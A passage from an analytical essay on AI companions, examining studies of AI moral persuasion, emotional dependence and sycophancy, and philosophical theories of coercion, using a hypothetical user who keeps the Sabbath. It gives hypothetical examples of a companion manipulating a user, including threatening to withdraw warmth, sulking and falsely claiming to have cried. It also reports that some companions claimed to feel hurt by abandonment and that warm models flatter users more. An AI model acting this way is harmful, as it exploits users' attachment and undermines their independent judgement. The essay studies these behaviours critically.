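Other researchers describe these bonds differently. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some call them parasocial, like a viewer's tie to a television presenter, because the companion has no human experience of its own. Others find that label too narrow for a system that can reply and remember. There are also good reasons to doubt De Freitas's argument. The first three markers would also fit a favourite radio programme, which someone might listen to every night, turn to after a bad day and miss when it goes off air. The fourth is harder to meet, because it requires the bond to help someone outside it. The UK trial found no improvement in people's social health, though a month may be too short for one to appear. Questionnaires add to the problem, because questions designed for human relationships will produce scores for a chatbot whether or not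 the bond is of the same kind.

The case that users become addicted is weaker. Addicts typically keep using something after it has begun to harm them, and the trial participants showed no measurable harm. Kirk and colleagues point out that higher doses of a drug usually worsen dependence, whereas their most relationship-seeking model put people off. They think companions are more likely to do damage by crowding out sleep, exercise and friends, though they accept that some vulnerable users have been harmed directly.

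Undue influence does not require a bond that meets a psychologist's definition of attachment. In *Quek v Beggs*, it was enough that a dying parishioner relied on her pastor and had almost no one else. Emotional dependence does not require meeting that definition either, since it concerns what a person would lose and how much that would hurt.

The most direct evidence comes from people who lost a companion. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Replika's users described something like grief when its maker removed erotic role-play, even though the companion was still there. Researchers heard mainly from people upset enough to talk about it, but those people clearly meet the first half of the definition.

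Researchers have barely studied the second half, the fear of losing a companion's approval. None of these studies measured whether users worry about what their companion thinks of them. Many people value companions because they don't judge, so users might have no disapproval to fear. Or a user might never have found out how much she would mind it. This may have been true of Miriam, whose companion had been on her side for months before the message about the Sabbath.

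### How many users are dependent?

Nobody has counted dependent users, so any figure is a guess from studies that measured other things. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 4% of UK adults used AI daily for companionship or emotional support, and the sample probably overrepresented keen users. People can become dependent with less frequent use, but someone who can happily go a week without her companion is unlikely to be badly hurt by losing it. If most dependent users are daily users, 4% is too high an estimate, because it would require every daily user to be dependent. Harm was visible in about one in ten of the donated chats, which suggests that most daily users are not dependent.

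On that reasoning, emotionally dependent users are probably a minority of regular companion users and around 1% of British adults or fewer, which could mean several hundred thousand people. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and it doesn't cover teenagers, whom the UK trials excluded.

The users most likely to become emotionally dependent are those who talk to a companion every day, for months, about their private lives. Those who treat it as a romantic partner or have few other people to confide in are even more likely to. A person's circumstances may matter as much as the product. In the UK trials, vulnerable people were more susceptible whichever version they used, and the researchers found no sign that warmth affected them more than it affected others.

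Miriam fits part of this description. She has talked to her companion six nights a week for months, mostly about things she would not tell a colleague. But she also has her sister and her congregation, and every week she puts her phone away for a whole day without apparent distress. She is probably attached to the companion but not yet dependent on it.

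## Does a bond with an AI make its moral arguments more persuasive?

Miriam's attachment to her companion may make her easier for it to persuade, since people generally give more weight to someone they like and trust. But she may also expect a companion to take her side, and feel more let down by its criticism than by a spreadsheet assistant's. Recent experiments have tested whether AI can shift moral judgements, and whether a warm manner or a good track record makes it more persuasive, but the participants had only just started using the system.

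### Can a short chat change a moral judgement?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral persuasion directly. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong judged eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, or a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them gave a third rating.

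In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. If the first rating was above 5, it raised excuses such as pressure or a lack of information, and if it was below 5, it raised points such as foreseeable harm and neglected duties. It did this mostly through questions and never revealed its aim. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

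| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed and stayed there, but they might have moved that way anyway. As with patients' scores in the therapy studies, extreme ratings tend to be closer to the middle when measured again (regression to the mean). Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this shift would look like persuasion.

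The researchers' overall measure makes the problem worse. If *a* is a participant's first rating and *b* a later one, they scored persuasion as (*b* − *a*)/*a* when the chatbot pushed upwards and (*a* − *b*)/*a* when it pushed downwards. In the neutral rounds they always used (*b* − *a*)/*a*. Suppose nobody is persuaded, but one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4. In the persuasion rounds, if the chatbot pushed the first rating down and the second up, these changes score 0.13 and 0.33, an average of 0.23. In the neutral rounds they score −0.13 and 0.33, an average of 0.10, so the chatbot would appear to have had an effect.

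Teng and colleagues therefore also compared each persuaded group with neutral rounds that had started on the same side of the scale. The immediate effect remained significant in both directions, though only barely for leniency (p = .045; the conventional threshold is .05), so five minutes with the chatbot probably changed some ratings.

The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Over the following two weeks, high ratings from the neutral rounds also fell, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about where they were. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion persisted, but the gap between the two groups narrowed, which doesn't support their claim that the effect grew stronger with time. Political persuasion can fade a great deal. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to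 1.9 points months later.

Another difficulty is that the neutral conversations weren't about morality. Spending five minutes discussing why a teacher might hit a student, and what harm it might do, may moderate anyone's opinion, so participants might have moved just as far after an even-handed discussion of the same case. A chatbot that pushed some people away from the middle would have been a better test, since neither second thoughts nor regression to the mean would move them in that direction.

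Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers also took this to mean that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because a person can like a salesman, and even find him convincing, while knowing that he is selling something.

The study's biggest limitation for Miriam's case is its choice of moral questions. The researchers picked the eight descriptions because people in a pilot study had given them middling ratings with middling confidence, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. But this also excluded deep commitments. Few people have organised their lives around an opinion on promoting relatives, and most could change it without damaging their relationships.

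These changes in judgement did not reliably affect how severely participants thought each offender should be punished. The chatbot's overall effect on the punishment ratings had disappeared after two weeks. The team also measured how much participants relied on AI for company but reports only the average, so it is unclear whether those who relied on it most changed their views most, and 53 people are too few to give a confident answer.

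### A warm manner

Warmth is an obvious possible source of any extra influence Miriam's companion has. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a simple kind of warmth on 407 UK adults. Participants read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved of this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

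The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the assistant, all of which presented the same counterarguments. The first version was plain. The second was warm, praising the participant's questions and adding emojis. The third was tailored, explaining its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The fourth was both warm and tailored.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. The version with both did about as well as the plain one, and the 3.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Among people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between versions.

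These results do not show that warmth makes AI less persuasive in general. The study was too small to detect effects of this size reliably, and such studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find. The warm and tailored answers also differed from the plain ones in length and readability. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant.

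The results for trust are also hard to interpret. People who thought the assistant more competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less far. If that pattern held for companions, an emotional bond might even protect Miriam. But the researchers measured trust after participants had made their decisions, and people who scored high on one kind of trust usually scored high on the other, which makes it hard to estimate their separate effects.

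Greetings and emojis are only a small part of what a companion offers. Participants spent just a few minutes with the warm assistant, so they had no reason to miss it afterwards. They also had no lifelong convictions about the flood barrier, because it was fictional. The UK trials used a much fuller kind of warmth but did not establish how it affects people's convictions.

Warmer models may also challenge users less often. In the UK trials, they were more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Yazan and colleagues, also report that training models to be warm can increase sycophancy.

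### Five days of advice

A relationship takes more than one conversation to form. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports on 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, with a different topic each day, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

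Participants felt slightly closer to the AI with each session, whichever version they had, and became slightly more willing to take its advice. People with a personalised AI were less willing than the others at the start, perhaps because the AI seemed presumptuous. But the version with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the difference may have come from its instructions on how to personalise its replies.

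Participants' closeness to the AI and their willingness to take its advice both rose, as one would expect if a growing bond increased its influence or if its advice was good. Over the same five days, participants came to see the AI as more useful and more competent, and sensible people take more advice from a competent adviser. The study cannot separate these explanations because everyone had the same number of sessions. The analysis also excluded the roughly one-tenth of participants who dropped out, who may have liked the AI least.

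Personalisation seems to have done little to create closeness, consistent with the UK trials' findings on memory. Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring a political argument to the listener makes it more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues cite one experiment in which GPT-4 could out-argue humans when it had personal information about its opponents, and a study of 77,000 people that found no benefit from personalisation. But most of these systems had only a few facts about each person, such as their age or politics. Miriam's companion can tell her that nine of her last ten Saturdays were lonely, which is a reason for her to reconsider the Sabbath, whereas her age would only help it choose its words.

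After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking an AI for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that people's comfort in asking other humans had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose AI used the questionnaire. Every group received AI advice, so it is hard to be sure that the conversations caused the fall. If they did, a companion could gain influence by making people less likely to seek independent advice, even if its arguments became no more persuasive. Miriam's sister might have an excellent reply to the remark about the Sabbath, but it can't help Miriam if she has stopped asking her sister for advice.

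None of the daily topics required the AI to question anyone's religion or morals, and the participants reported their own willingness to take advice. There is also some evidence that people don't blindly accept moral advice from AI. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

### A good record

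People listen to old friends partly because those friends have been right before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can earn a hearing in the same way. In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then got advice from an AI on five of them. About half could discuss each puzzle with it for up to five minutes, while the rest read a one-line hint.

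The researchers told the AI which answer to defend. A helpful AI defended the correct answer to each of the first four puzzles, and an unhelpful one defended a wrong answer each time. On the fifth, both defended a wrong answer to students who had answered correctly and were, on average, 95% sure. Only some students learned the correct answer after each round. The table shows how many of the students who talked to the AI switched to its wrong answer on the fifth puzzle.

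| | AI with a helpful record | AI with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

A good record made the AI far more persuasive, but only when students could see that the record was good. The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the AI detectably less persuasive.

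The students trusted the AI from the beginning and mostly learned from feedback to stop trusting a bad one. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, the helpful AI won 83% of its first disagreements and 90% of its last, an increase that could be due to chance. An AI that had been right only half the time won 55% of its last disagreements. A helpful record made no significant difference for human advisers, whom the researchers had recruited from an online panel. The human advisers sometimes defended correct answers with bad explanations, so they may have gotten less credit for being right.

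Nobody will tell Miriam next week whether she was right about the Sabbath, so her question resembles the puzzles without feedback, and bad moral advice might never reduce her trust in an AI. But she does get feedback on other things, such as recipes and train times. If the companion is usually right about those, she may come to think of it as reliable and trust it on religion too. Jones and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer, since the last puzzle was of the same general kind as the first four.

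The researchers also analysed what the AI said. When it flattered the other person in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how that person had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed friendly. Flattery was not necessary either. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive although it flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5.

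These students had no bond with the AI, only five conversations that lasted a little over a minute on average in the first experiment. The study shows that people may trust an AI a great deal before forming a relationship with it. That leaves less room for a bond to add to its influence, at least on questions where people expect a computer to know the answer. Moral questions may be different, because someone who trusts an unfamiliar AI about physics may still want to know and like an adviser before listening to its opinion of her religion.

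### When people resist

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, confident people were somewhat harder to persuade, but mainly when they were right. The researchers estimate that an AI would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer and were 50% sure of it, but only 60% of those who were 90% sure. Among people with the wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. Perhaps those who were confident and right had reasons that withstood the AI's arguments.

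Miriam may be at least as confident about the Sabbath, and if she changed her mind, she would lose her Friday evenings with friends. A student loses nothing by giving up his answer to a puzzle. The high rates of persuasion in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how Miriam would respond if a companion questioned her faith.

People sometimes respond to an argument by shifting their view away from it, which psychologists call a backfire effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened when a chatbot's argument clashed with a person's values. The researchers asked 336 Americans to rate their support for defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after a conversation with a chatbot. One chatbot argued for more spending, one argued for less, and one was neutral.

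Support rose by an average of 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for more spending and fell by 0.25 points with the neutral one, a statistically significant difference. Support fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for less spending, but that drop was not significantly different from the neutral chatbot's.

The evidence for backfire is much weaker than Wise and colleagues suggest. Of the 62 liberals who heard the case for more spending, 37% moved towards it and 11% moved away. Among liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot, 13% lowered their rating, so the argument drove away no more of them than an even-handed conversation did. Wise and colleagues count another 32 liberals as examples of backfire or entrenchment because they argued passionately with the chatbot, but their ratings did not change. Some were already at the bottom of the scale and could not go lower.

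The results for conservatives are slightly better evidence. Of the 35 who heard the case for less spending, 12 raised their support, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people could easily be chance. The researchers also excluded 178 of the 514 people they had recruited, including some who had not sent enough messages. Anyone annoyed enough to leave would also have been excluded.

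The experiment also didn't really compare appeals to different values. The researchers instructed both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism, one to justify cuts and the other to justify essential spending, so mainly their conclusions differed. The study therefore doesn't show whether Miriam would respond better to an argument from her own values, such as "the Sabbath is supposed to be a joy", than to one about how much she could get done on a Saturday. If she would, a companion has an advantage over a stranger, because she has told it what she values.

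Resistance might also depend on who is speaking. If an unfamiliar chatbot irritates Miriam, she can close the window. With her companion, she might argue back for longer because she expects to talk to it again. Or she might agree only to keep the peace, and researchers who asked for her opinion at the end of the conversation could mistake that for persuasion.

### An experiment that would answer the question

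None of these five studies combines an established bond with a challenge to a deep commitment, and none covers religious belief. Teng and colleagues come closest to addressing the moral question, and Akbulut and colleagues come closest to addressing the relationship. Simply combining the two approaches would still not separate the effect of the bond from the effect of the companion's knowledge.

A better experiment would recruit adults who have talked to a companion almost every day for at least six months. Each participant would name a deep commitment, such as keeping the Sabbath, and be randomly assigned to discuss it with either her own companion or an unfamiliar assistant. Both would run on the same model and use the same arguments. With her permission, the assistant would also receive a summary of what she had told her companion, so that both had the same personal details, such as her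 loneliness on Saturdays.

The researchers would also randomly decide what kind of conversation took place. Half of the conversations would challenge the conviction, and half would discuss it even-handedly. This avoids the problem with the conversations about cats and dogs, because everyone spends the same time thinking about the same commitment. There would be four groups, and the effect of the bond would be

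(*C*₁ − *C*₀) − (*A*₁ − *A*₀),

where *C* and *A* are the average changes in belief among people who talked to their companion and to the assistant, and 1 and 0 stand for the challenging and even-handed conversations. If the companion's challenge weakened belief by 8 points more than an even-handed talk did, and the assistant's weakened it by 5 points more, the bond would account for 3 points.

Detecting an effect that small would require a large sample. Suppose individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 5,600 in all. A 6-point effect would require about 1,400 people altogether. If 4% of adults use AI daily for companionship or support, as in Kirk and colleagues' survey, the researchers would have to screen at least 35,000 adults to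 find 1,400 who do, and more after excluding those without a long-standing companion or a suitable conviction.

Participants should report their beliefs privately to the researchers before the conversation, the next day and six months later, with a promise that the companion will never see the answers. The researchers should also ask about behavior, such as whether participants kept the Sabbath, ate meat or went to church. If a participant told her companion that she agreed but told the researchers that she didn't, she was probably being polite or avoiding the companion's disapproval.

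A further test could show whether fear of disapproval changes what users believe as well as what they say. Before the challenge, half of the companions would promise to be just as warm whatever the user decided. If beliefs changed less among users who heard the promise, some of the other users had probably changed theirs to keep the companion's approval. If the promise made no difference, the bond might persuade through trust instead, though some users might not have believed the promise.

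An unfamiliar assistant that knows about Miriam's divorce might still unsettle her and so be less persuasive, which would make the bond look more powerful than it is. A companion that suddenly delivered a prepared argument might seem unlike itself, and the researchers would then underestimate the bond's effect. They could avoid both problems by randomly giving a warm or a cold companion to people who had none, as in the UK trials, but a strong bond might take many months to form.

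The ethical problem is harder because the experiment, if it worked, would lead some people to give up their religion. The researchers could warn participants that an AI would question one of their convictions, give everyone the opposing arguments afterwards, and offer them a person to talk to. They could also recruit only people who were already reconsidering a belief and wanted to hear arguments about it, including atheists who were drawn to religion. Those people would probably be easier to persuade than someone with settled convictions, so the results might exaggerate the effect on Miriam.

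An ethics committee would be least likely to approve the study for devout people who depend heavily on a companion and have not asked to be challenged. Providers may be able to learn something about these users without arranging challenges, because their systems already make unprompted remarks about religion. A provider that gives some users a warmer model before others could compare how the two groups respond to these remarks. It would need users' consent to study such private conversations, and outside researchers to check the results.

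## Is a challenge from a companion coercive, or only more influential?

Even if that experiment found that a bond makes a companion more persuasive, it would not show that the companion coerces anyone. Good teachers are more persuasive than bad ones, and that doesn't make their lessons coercive. But *The Code That Binds Us*, a 2024 paper by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues on relationships between people and AI assistants, warns that an AI could exploit users' feelings for it to "manipulate or even coerce them into believing" something they would otherwise reject.

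The argument for calling a companion's challenge coercive runs roughly as follows:

1. A user who depends on a companion finds its challenge harder to resist than the same challenge from a tool-like assistant.
2. Influence is coercive when refusal carries an unacceptable cost.
3. For a dependent user, losing the companion or its approval is such a cost.
4. Therefore, the companion's challenge is more coercive than the assistant's.

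The conclusion does not follow from these premises. Losing her companion might be terrible for a user, but that gives her a reason to obey it only if she thinks she would lose it by disobeying. If Miriam ignores the message about the Sabbath, the companion will presumably go back to the recipe. The argument needs the further premise that refusing the challenge puts the relationship at risk, which is true of only some challenges.

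Nobody has yet tested whether people who have bonded with a companion find its challenges harder to resist. Even if they do, that would not make the challenges coercive. A student who follows a proof step by step may find its conclusion impossible to resist, but her teacher has not coerced her.

### Questions, warnings and threats

The premise that a challenge is coercive if ignoring it has unacceptable consequences is too broad. If a doctor tells a patient that he will probably die unless he gives up drinking, ignoring her has unacceptable consequences, but she is only warning him. She would be coercing him if she threatened to cause the harm herself.

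Robert Nozick built this difference into an essay of 1969 that shaped most later work on coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces his definition to six conditions. Applied to Miriam, a companion coerces her into giving up the Sabbath if and only if:

- it aims to stop her keeping the Sabbath;
- it communicates a claim to her;
- the claim indicates that if she keeps the Sabbath, the companion will do something that makes keeping it less attractive than giving it up;
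- she finds the claim credible;
- she stops keeping the Sabbath;
- she stops partly to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose the companion asks Miriam, "What does the Sabbath give you these days?" The question might keep her awake, but it does not indicate that the companion will do anything if she keeps observing the Sabbath. Suppose instead it writes, "I feel so far from you whenever you disappear. I'm not sure I can stay this open with someone who keeps doing it." If she believes this and gives up the Sabbath to keep the companion's affection, the message seems to meet Nozick's conditions for coercion.

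If Miriam reads the same message and puts her phone away on Friday as usual, Nozick would say the companion had only attempted coercion. Some philosophers distinguish coercion, which has to succeed, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt. Coerciveness is the more useful idea for judging companions, because the message is equally objectionable whether or not she gives in.

A calm question can also carry a threat if the user has learned what follows a wrong answer. In *Sulking into Sex*, Patwardhan (2024) studies people who agree to unwanted sex because their partners sulk when they refuse. One 71-year-old woman had agreed to it for years, apparently to keep her husband from sulking. If Miriam's companion had been curt with her every Sunday for a month, "Are you keeping the Sabbath this week?" might be enough to threaten her, even though someone who read only that message would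 see nothing wrong with it.

In the kind of coercion Patwardhan describes, the person applying the pressure has caused the other person's expectation, at least recklessly. If the companion has never been cold and Miriam dreads its coldness only because she is so attached to it, the pressure she feels is real, but nobody has threatened her. In *Larissis*, the European Court of Human Rights was willing to count pressure that the officers had not consciously applied. The court asked whether the pressure was improper, which is a broader question than whether anyone made a threat.

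### Does the companion owe her its warmth?

Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise go. A passer-by can normally keep her purse without anyone hurting her, so a robber's demand makes her worse off and is a threat. A travel agent who sells holidays is making an offer, because a customer who declines is no worse off than before.

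Nozick noticed that "normally" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and proposes to spare him a beating if the slave does some task. Being spared is better than what usually happens, but the owner shouldn't beat him at all, so the proposal is still a threat. When these two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer.

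Miriam's companion has been warm for months and she would like that to continue, so on Nozick's theory its hint about being less open is a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard modern account, would ask whether carrying out the hint would leave her worse off than she ought to be, which often means asking whether it would violate her rights. If she has no right to the companion's warmth, the hint is not a threat in his sense. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought that different disputes could call for different baselines.

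A person usually has the right to end a relationship. *Sex under pressure*, by the philosopher Scott Anderson, discusses Sarah Conly's view that a man may tell his partner he will leave if she won't have sex with him. The man intends her fear of losing him to change her mind, but Conly denies that anyone can claim coercion "just because the prospect of pain changes behavior". She does not extend this freedom to employers who use their economic power to get sex, or to parents and teachers who use their authority to do so.

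Some sources define coercion more broadly than others. The US Office on Women's Health's *Sexual coercion* counts a threat to end a relationship as coercion, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deliberately excludes disapproval, wheedling and emotional manipulation from its discussion. Some of the disagreement about companions is therefore only about what the word means, and someone who thinks a companion's coldness isn't coercive may still think it cruel.

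Patwardhan thinks Conly is too permissive about partners who stay and sulk. A sulker withdraws affection while staying close enough for the other person to notice, and often blames her for something that isn't wrong. The blame can make her feel guilty, leave her to repair the relationship, or convince her that a permissible act is wrong. Patwardhan concludes that such blame often wrongs her, so the prospect of more can coerce her, even over something as minor as the colour of an office wall.

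A companion that sulked every Sunday might convince Miriam that keeping the Sabbath was unkind. But Patwardhan's argument depends on the blame being mistaken. If a companion sulked at a user for eating meat, we would have to decide whether eating meat is wrong before calling the sulking coercive. A court or regulator would then be ruling on the user's morals, which is the danger the Greek and Indian conversion laws illustrate.

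Companions offer a way to avoid this. The partner in Conly's example has his own life to lead and may not want to spend it in a relationship without sex. Manzini and colleagues assume that AI assistants have no experiences. If that is right, a companion's coldness protects no interest of its own and mainly puts pressure on the user. The user also can't put the same pressure on the companion, because her anger or disappointment doesn't hurt it. These are reasons to object to warmth that depends on a user's beliefs, whether about meat or the Sabbath.

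They do not give Miriam a right to a companion for life. A café may close for good, but that does not entitle it to serve only customers who give up the Sabbath.

### Could she reasonably refuse?

A wrongful threat can still be too trivial to coerce anyone. Wertheimer's test also requires that the person has no reasonable choice except to give in. Patwardhan takes this to mean that the person must have no easy remedy, and that giving in must be less harmful, by an ordinary person's standards, than facing the threat or finding a way out.

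Miriam could probably refuse. She could ring her sister or try another companion the same evening, whereas if she gave up the Sabbath, she might lose the people she spends Friday nights with. The dying parishioner in *Quek v Beggs* had hardly anyone besides her pastor and his wife. A user that isolated might reasonably give up a religious practice to keep the only companion she hears from every day.

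Under this test, the more a belief matters to someone, the worse a threat must be to make giving it up reasonable. A companion could therefore coerce a user into missing one church service with a much milder threat than it would need to coerce her into leaving the church. But she might still leave gradually, by missing one service after another, each time because going did not seem worth a quarrel with the companion.

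Joel Feinberg measured coercion by how much pressure a threat puts on the particular person, so the threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone who is terrified of being patted. This account fits emotional dependence well, since a user may be desolate without a chatbot's approval even if most people wouldn't mind losing it. However, it also makes very tempting offers coercive, and few people would say that a lottery company coerces its customers by raising the jackpot.

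Joan McGregor's theory comes closest to the argument about dependence. She was writing about markets, where a weaker party may have no alternative to dealing with a stronger one, who may influence whether the weaker party loses their health or security. McGregor thinks the stronger party coerces the weaker one by taking advantage of this position. A companion could hold a similar position over a lonely user, but on this theory it would coerce the user only by using that power, not merely by being important to them.

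David Zimmerman describes an employer who prevents a destitute islander from leaving, for instance by stopping anyone from building boats, and then offers him work for a pittance. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the islander would have had a better option if the employer had left him alone. By the same reasoning, a companion that had talked Miriam out of seeing her sister could not defend itself by saying that it was only offering her company.

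There is little evidence on how free users feel to refuse. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults a companion called Day for a month. Some felt "pushed" when Day persisted with a subject, but they could give it a minimal answer or leave, and they controlled when conversations began and ended. They had known Day for only a few weeks, so they probably had little to lose by leaving.

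Leaving can be harder for long-term users. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt compelled to look after their companions' stated needs and ashamed of "abandoning" them. Some companions reportedly described themselves as hurt by abandonment or afraid of it. Guilt is therefore another possible downside of refusing, which the original argument leaves out.

### Can a threat change a belief?

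A threat gives someone a reason to say or do something, but it is not evidence that a belief is false. Miriam could tell the companion that she had given up the Sabbath while still keeping it in secret. John Stuart Mill, who thought public opinion could coerce people as effectively as the law, wrote that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them".

Miriam's belief might still change later. After six Saturdays of shopping and errands, she might find it hard to go back to keeping the Sabbath. She might also decide that it had never mattered much, because otherwise she would have to admit that she gave it up to please a chatbot. This is the most plausible way to coerce people into believing something, as Manzini and colleagues put it: the threat changes what someone does, and her beliefs then follow.

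### Where the messages fall

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp place influences on a scale by how much they control a person. Persuasion by reasons never controls her, while coercion, which uses a threat she can't resist, always does. Manipulation covers most of the cases in between, including lies and any threat she could resist. For Faden and Beauchamp, whether a threat can be resisted depends on the particular person, so the same threat can coerce one user and only manipulate another.

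Asking Miriam what the Sabbath gives her invites her to reason about it, so the question is persuasion even if she depends on the companion. The companion's hint about being less open with her is manipulation if she can resist it, as she probably can. The same hint could be coercion if the user talks to nobody else and can't face losing the companion. The companion's false claim that it had cried all Saturday is still manipulation.

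The message Miriam actually received, "I think you should stop keeping them," appears to be only blunt advice she had not asked for, and none of these. It would be manipulation if the provider had secretly designed the companion to discourage keeping the Sabbath, but she could not tell that from the message.

Dependence therefore can't turn a question into a threat, but it can make a threat too strong for the user to resist. It also lets a companion pressure a user by threatening to be less open with them, which most assistants can't do. If the spreadsheet assistant made that threat to Miriam, she would be baffled and switch to another program.

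Bloche, in *Beyond Autonomy*, describes Faden and Beauchamp's model of coercion as requiring an agent who acts purposefully. If a language model has no purposes and nobody designed the hint, the hint can't be coercion in their sense. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts theories that focus on the coercer with those that explain coercion by how a threat changes the victim's situation. The second kind fits software better, because an isolated user who believes the hint faces the same choice whether or not it was intended.

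### Don't friends challenge each other?

Someone might reply that companions ought to challenge their users because real friends do. A friend who watched Miriam spend one miserable Saturday after another and never mentioned it would be a poor friend. On this view, a rule against moral challenges would make companions pleasant but useless.

Philosophers writing on what friends should believe about each other have mostly emphasised loyalty. In *Friendship and Belief* (2004), Simon Keller imagines a woman about to read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually poor. He thinks a good friend would expect her poems to be better than the evidence suggests. In *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006), Sarah Stroud argues that when we hear a friend has behaved badly, we question the story more closely and look harder for a kind explanation than we would for a stranger.

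Keller and Stroud write about our opinions of a friend's character and abilities. Their arguments allow Miriam's friends to doubt that God commanded the Sabbath, and to say so, but suggest that a friend should start with a generous view of why she keeps it. Before telling her to stop, he might wonder whether Friday night made the long afternoons worth it to her, or whether the trouble was the divorce and not the rules. The companion immediately concluded that the rules she followed were harming her.

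Loyalty may also make Miriam less careful. If she sees the companion as a friend, she will tend to assume that it meant well, and she may dismiss the thought that the provider gains from her Saturdays. Unlike the companion, a human friend usually has something to lose by giving bad advice. He may have to face her sister at the next family wedding, and if he has hurt Miriam, she can stop seeing him.

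*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) argues that how we should design and use a social AI depends on the role it fills. For instance, a boss may give orders to an employee, but not the other way around. If a companion is meant to be a friend, it may reasonably speak more freely than a therapist would. But it would also have a friend's obligations, and a friend who makes affection depend on agreement is failing as a friend.

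### Influence by affection and by authority

Another objection is that the spreadsheet assistant might be the more dangerous of Miriam's two programs. People expect a friend to have opinions and may discount them, but they may take an assistant's plain answer as fact. In the experiments on persuasion, a plain assistant was at least as persuasive as a warm one, and students gave up correct answers on the advice of an AI they had just started using.

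Manzini and colleagues cite other evidence that tools influence people without any friendship. When researchers biased writing assistants for or against a contested topic, the assistants shifted their users' opinions on it. People in emergencies have followed a robot's directions even after watching it navigate badly, and drivers have made dangerous manoeuvres by following their satnav.

The law of undue influence does not require affection either. Judges presume that a solicitor has influence over her client. He may dislike her and still sign whatever she gives him, because he assumes she knows the law.

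This objection refutes the claim that companions are always more influential. On a question of medicine or ancient history, a neutral-sounding assistant might well persuade Miriam more easily than her companion could. If it told her that scholars had shown the Sabbath to be a late invention, she might not think to ask which scholars.

Authority and affection influence people in different ways. Someone who defers to an assistant does so because she thinks it is probably right. She can ask another assistant for a second opinion without feeling disloyal, and the first will still help her with other tasks if she rejects its answer. Someone who defers to a companion may also think it is right, or she may be afraid of losing its affection. The companion has something to threaten her with only if she has that fear.

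An assistant with authority can therefore mislead a user badly without coercing her. It could coerce her only if she needed something from it that she couldn't get elsewhere, as a patient needs his surgeon to operate. Many companions will have both kinds of influence. Miriam's companion is kind, and it is probably also right about oven temperatures and train times. She might not know whether she was trusting it or trying to please it.

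### What if companions mostly agree?

Warm models can be quite sycophantic, so a companion may influence a user more often by agreeing with what she already believes than by arguing with her. Concern about companions that challenge people's beliefs may also be misdirected for this reason.

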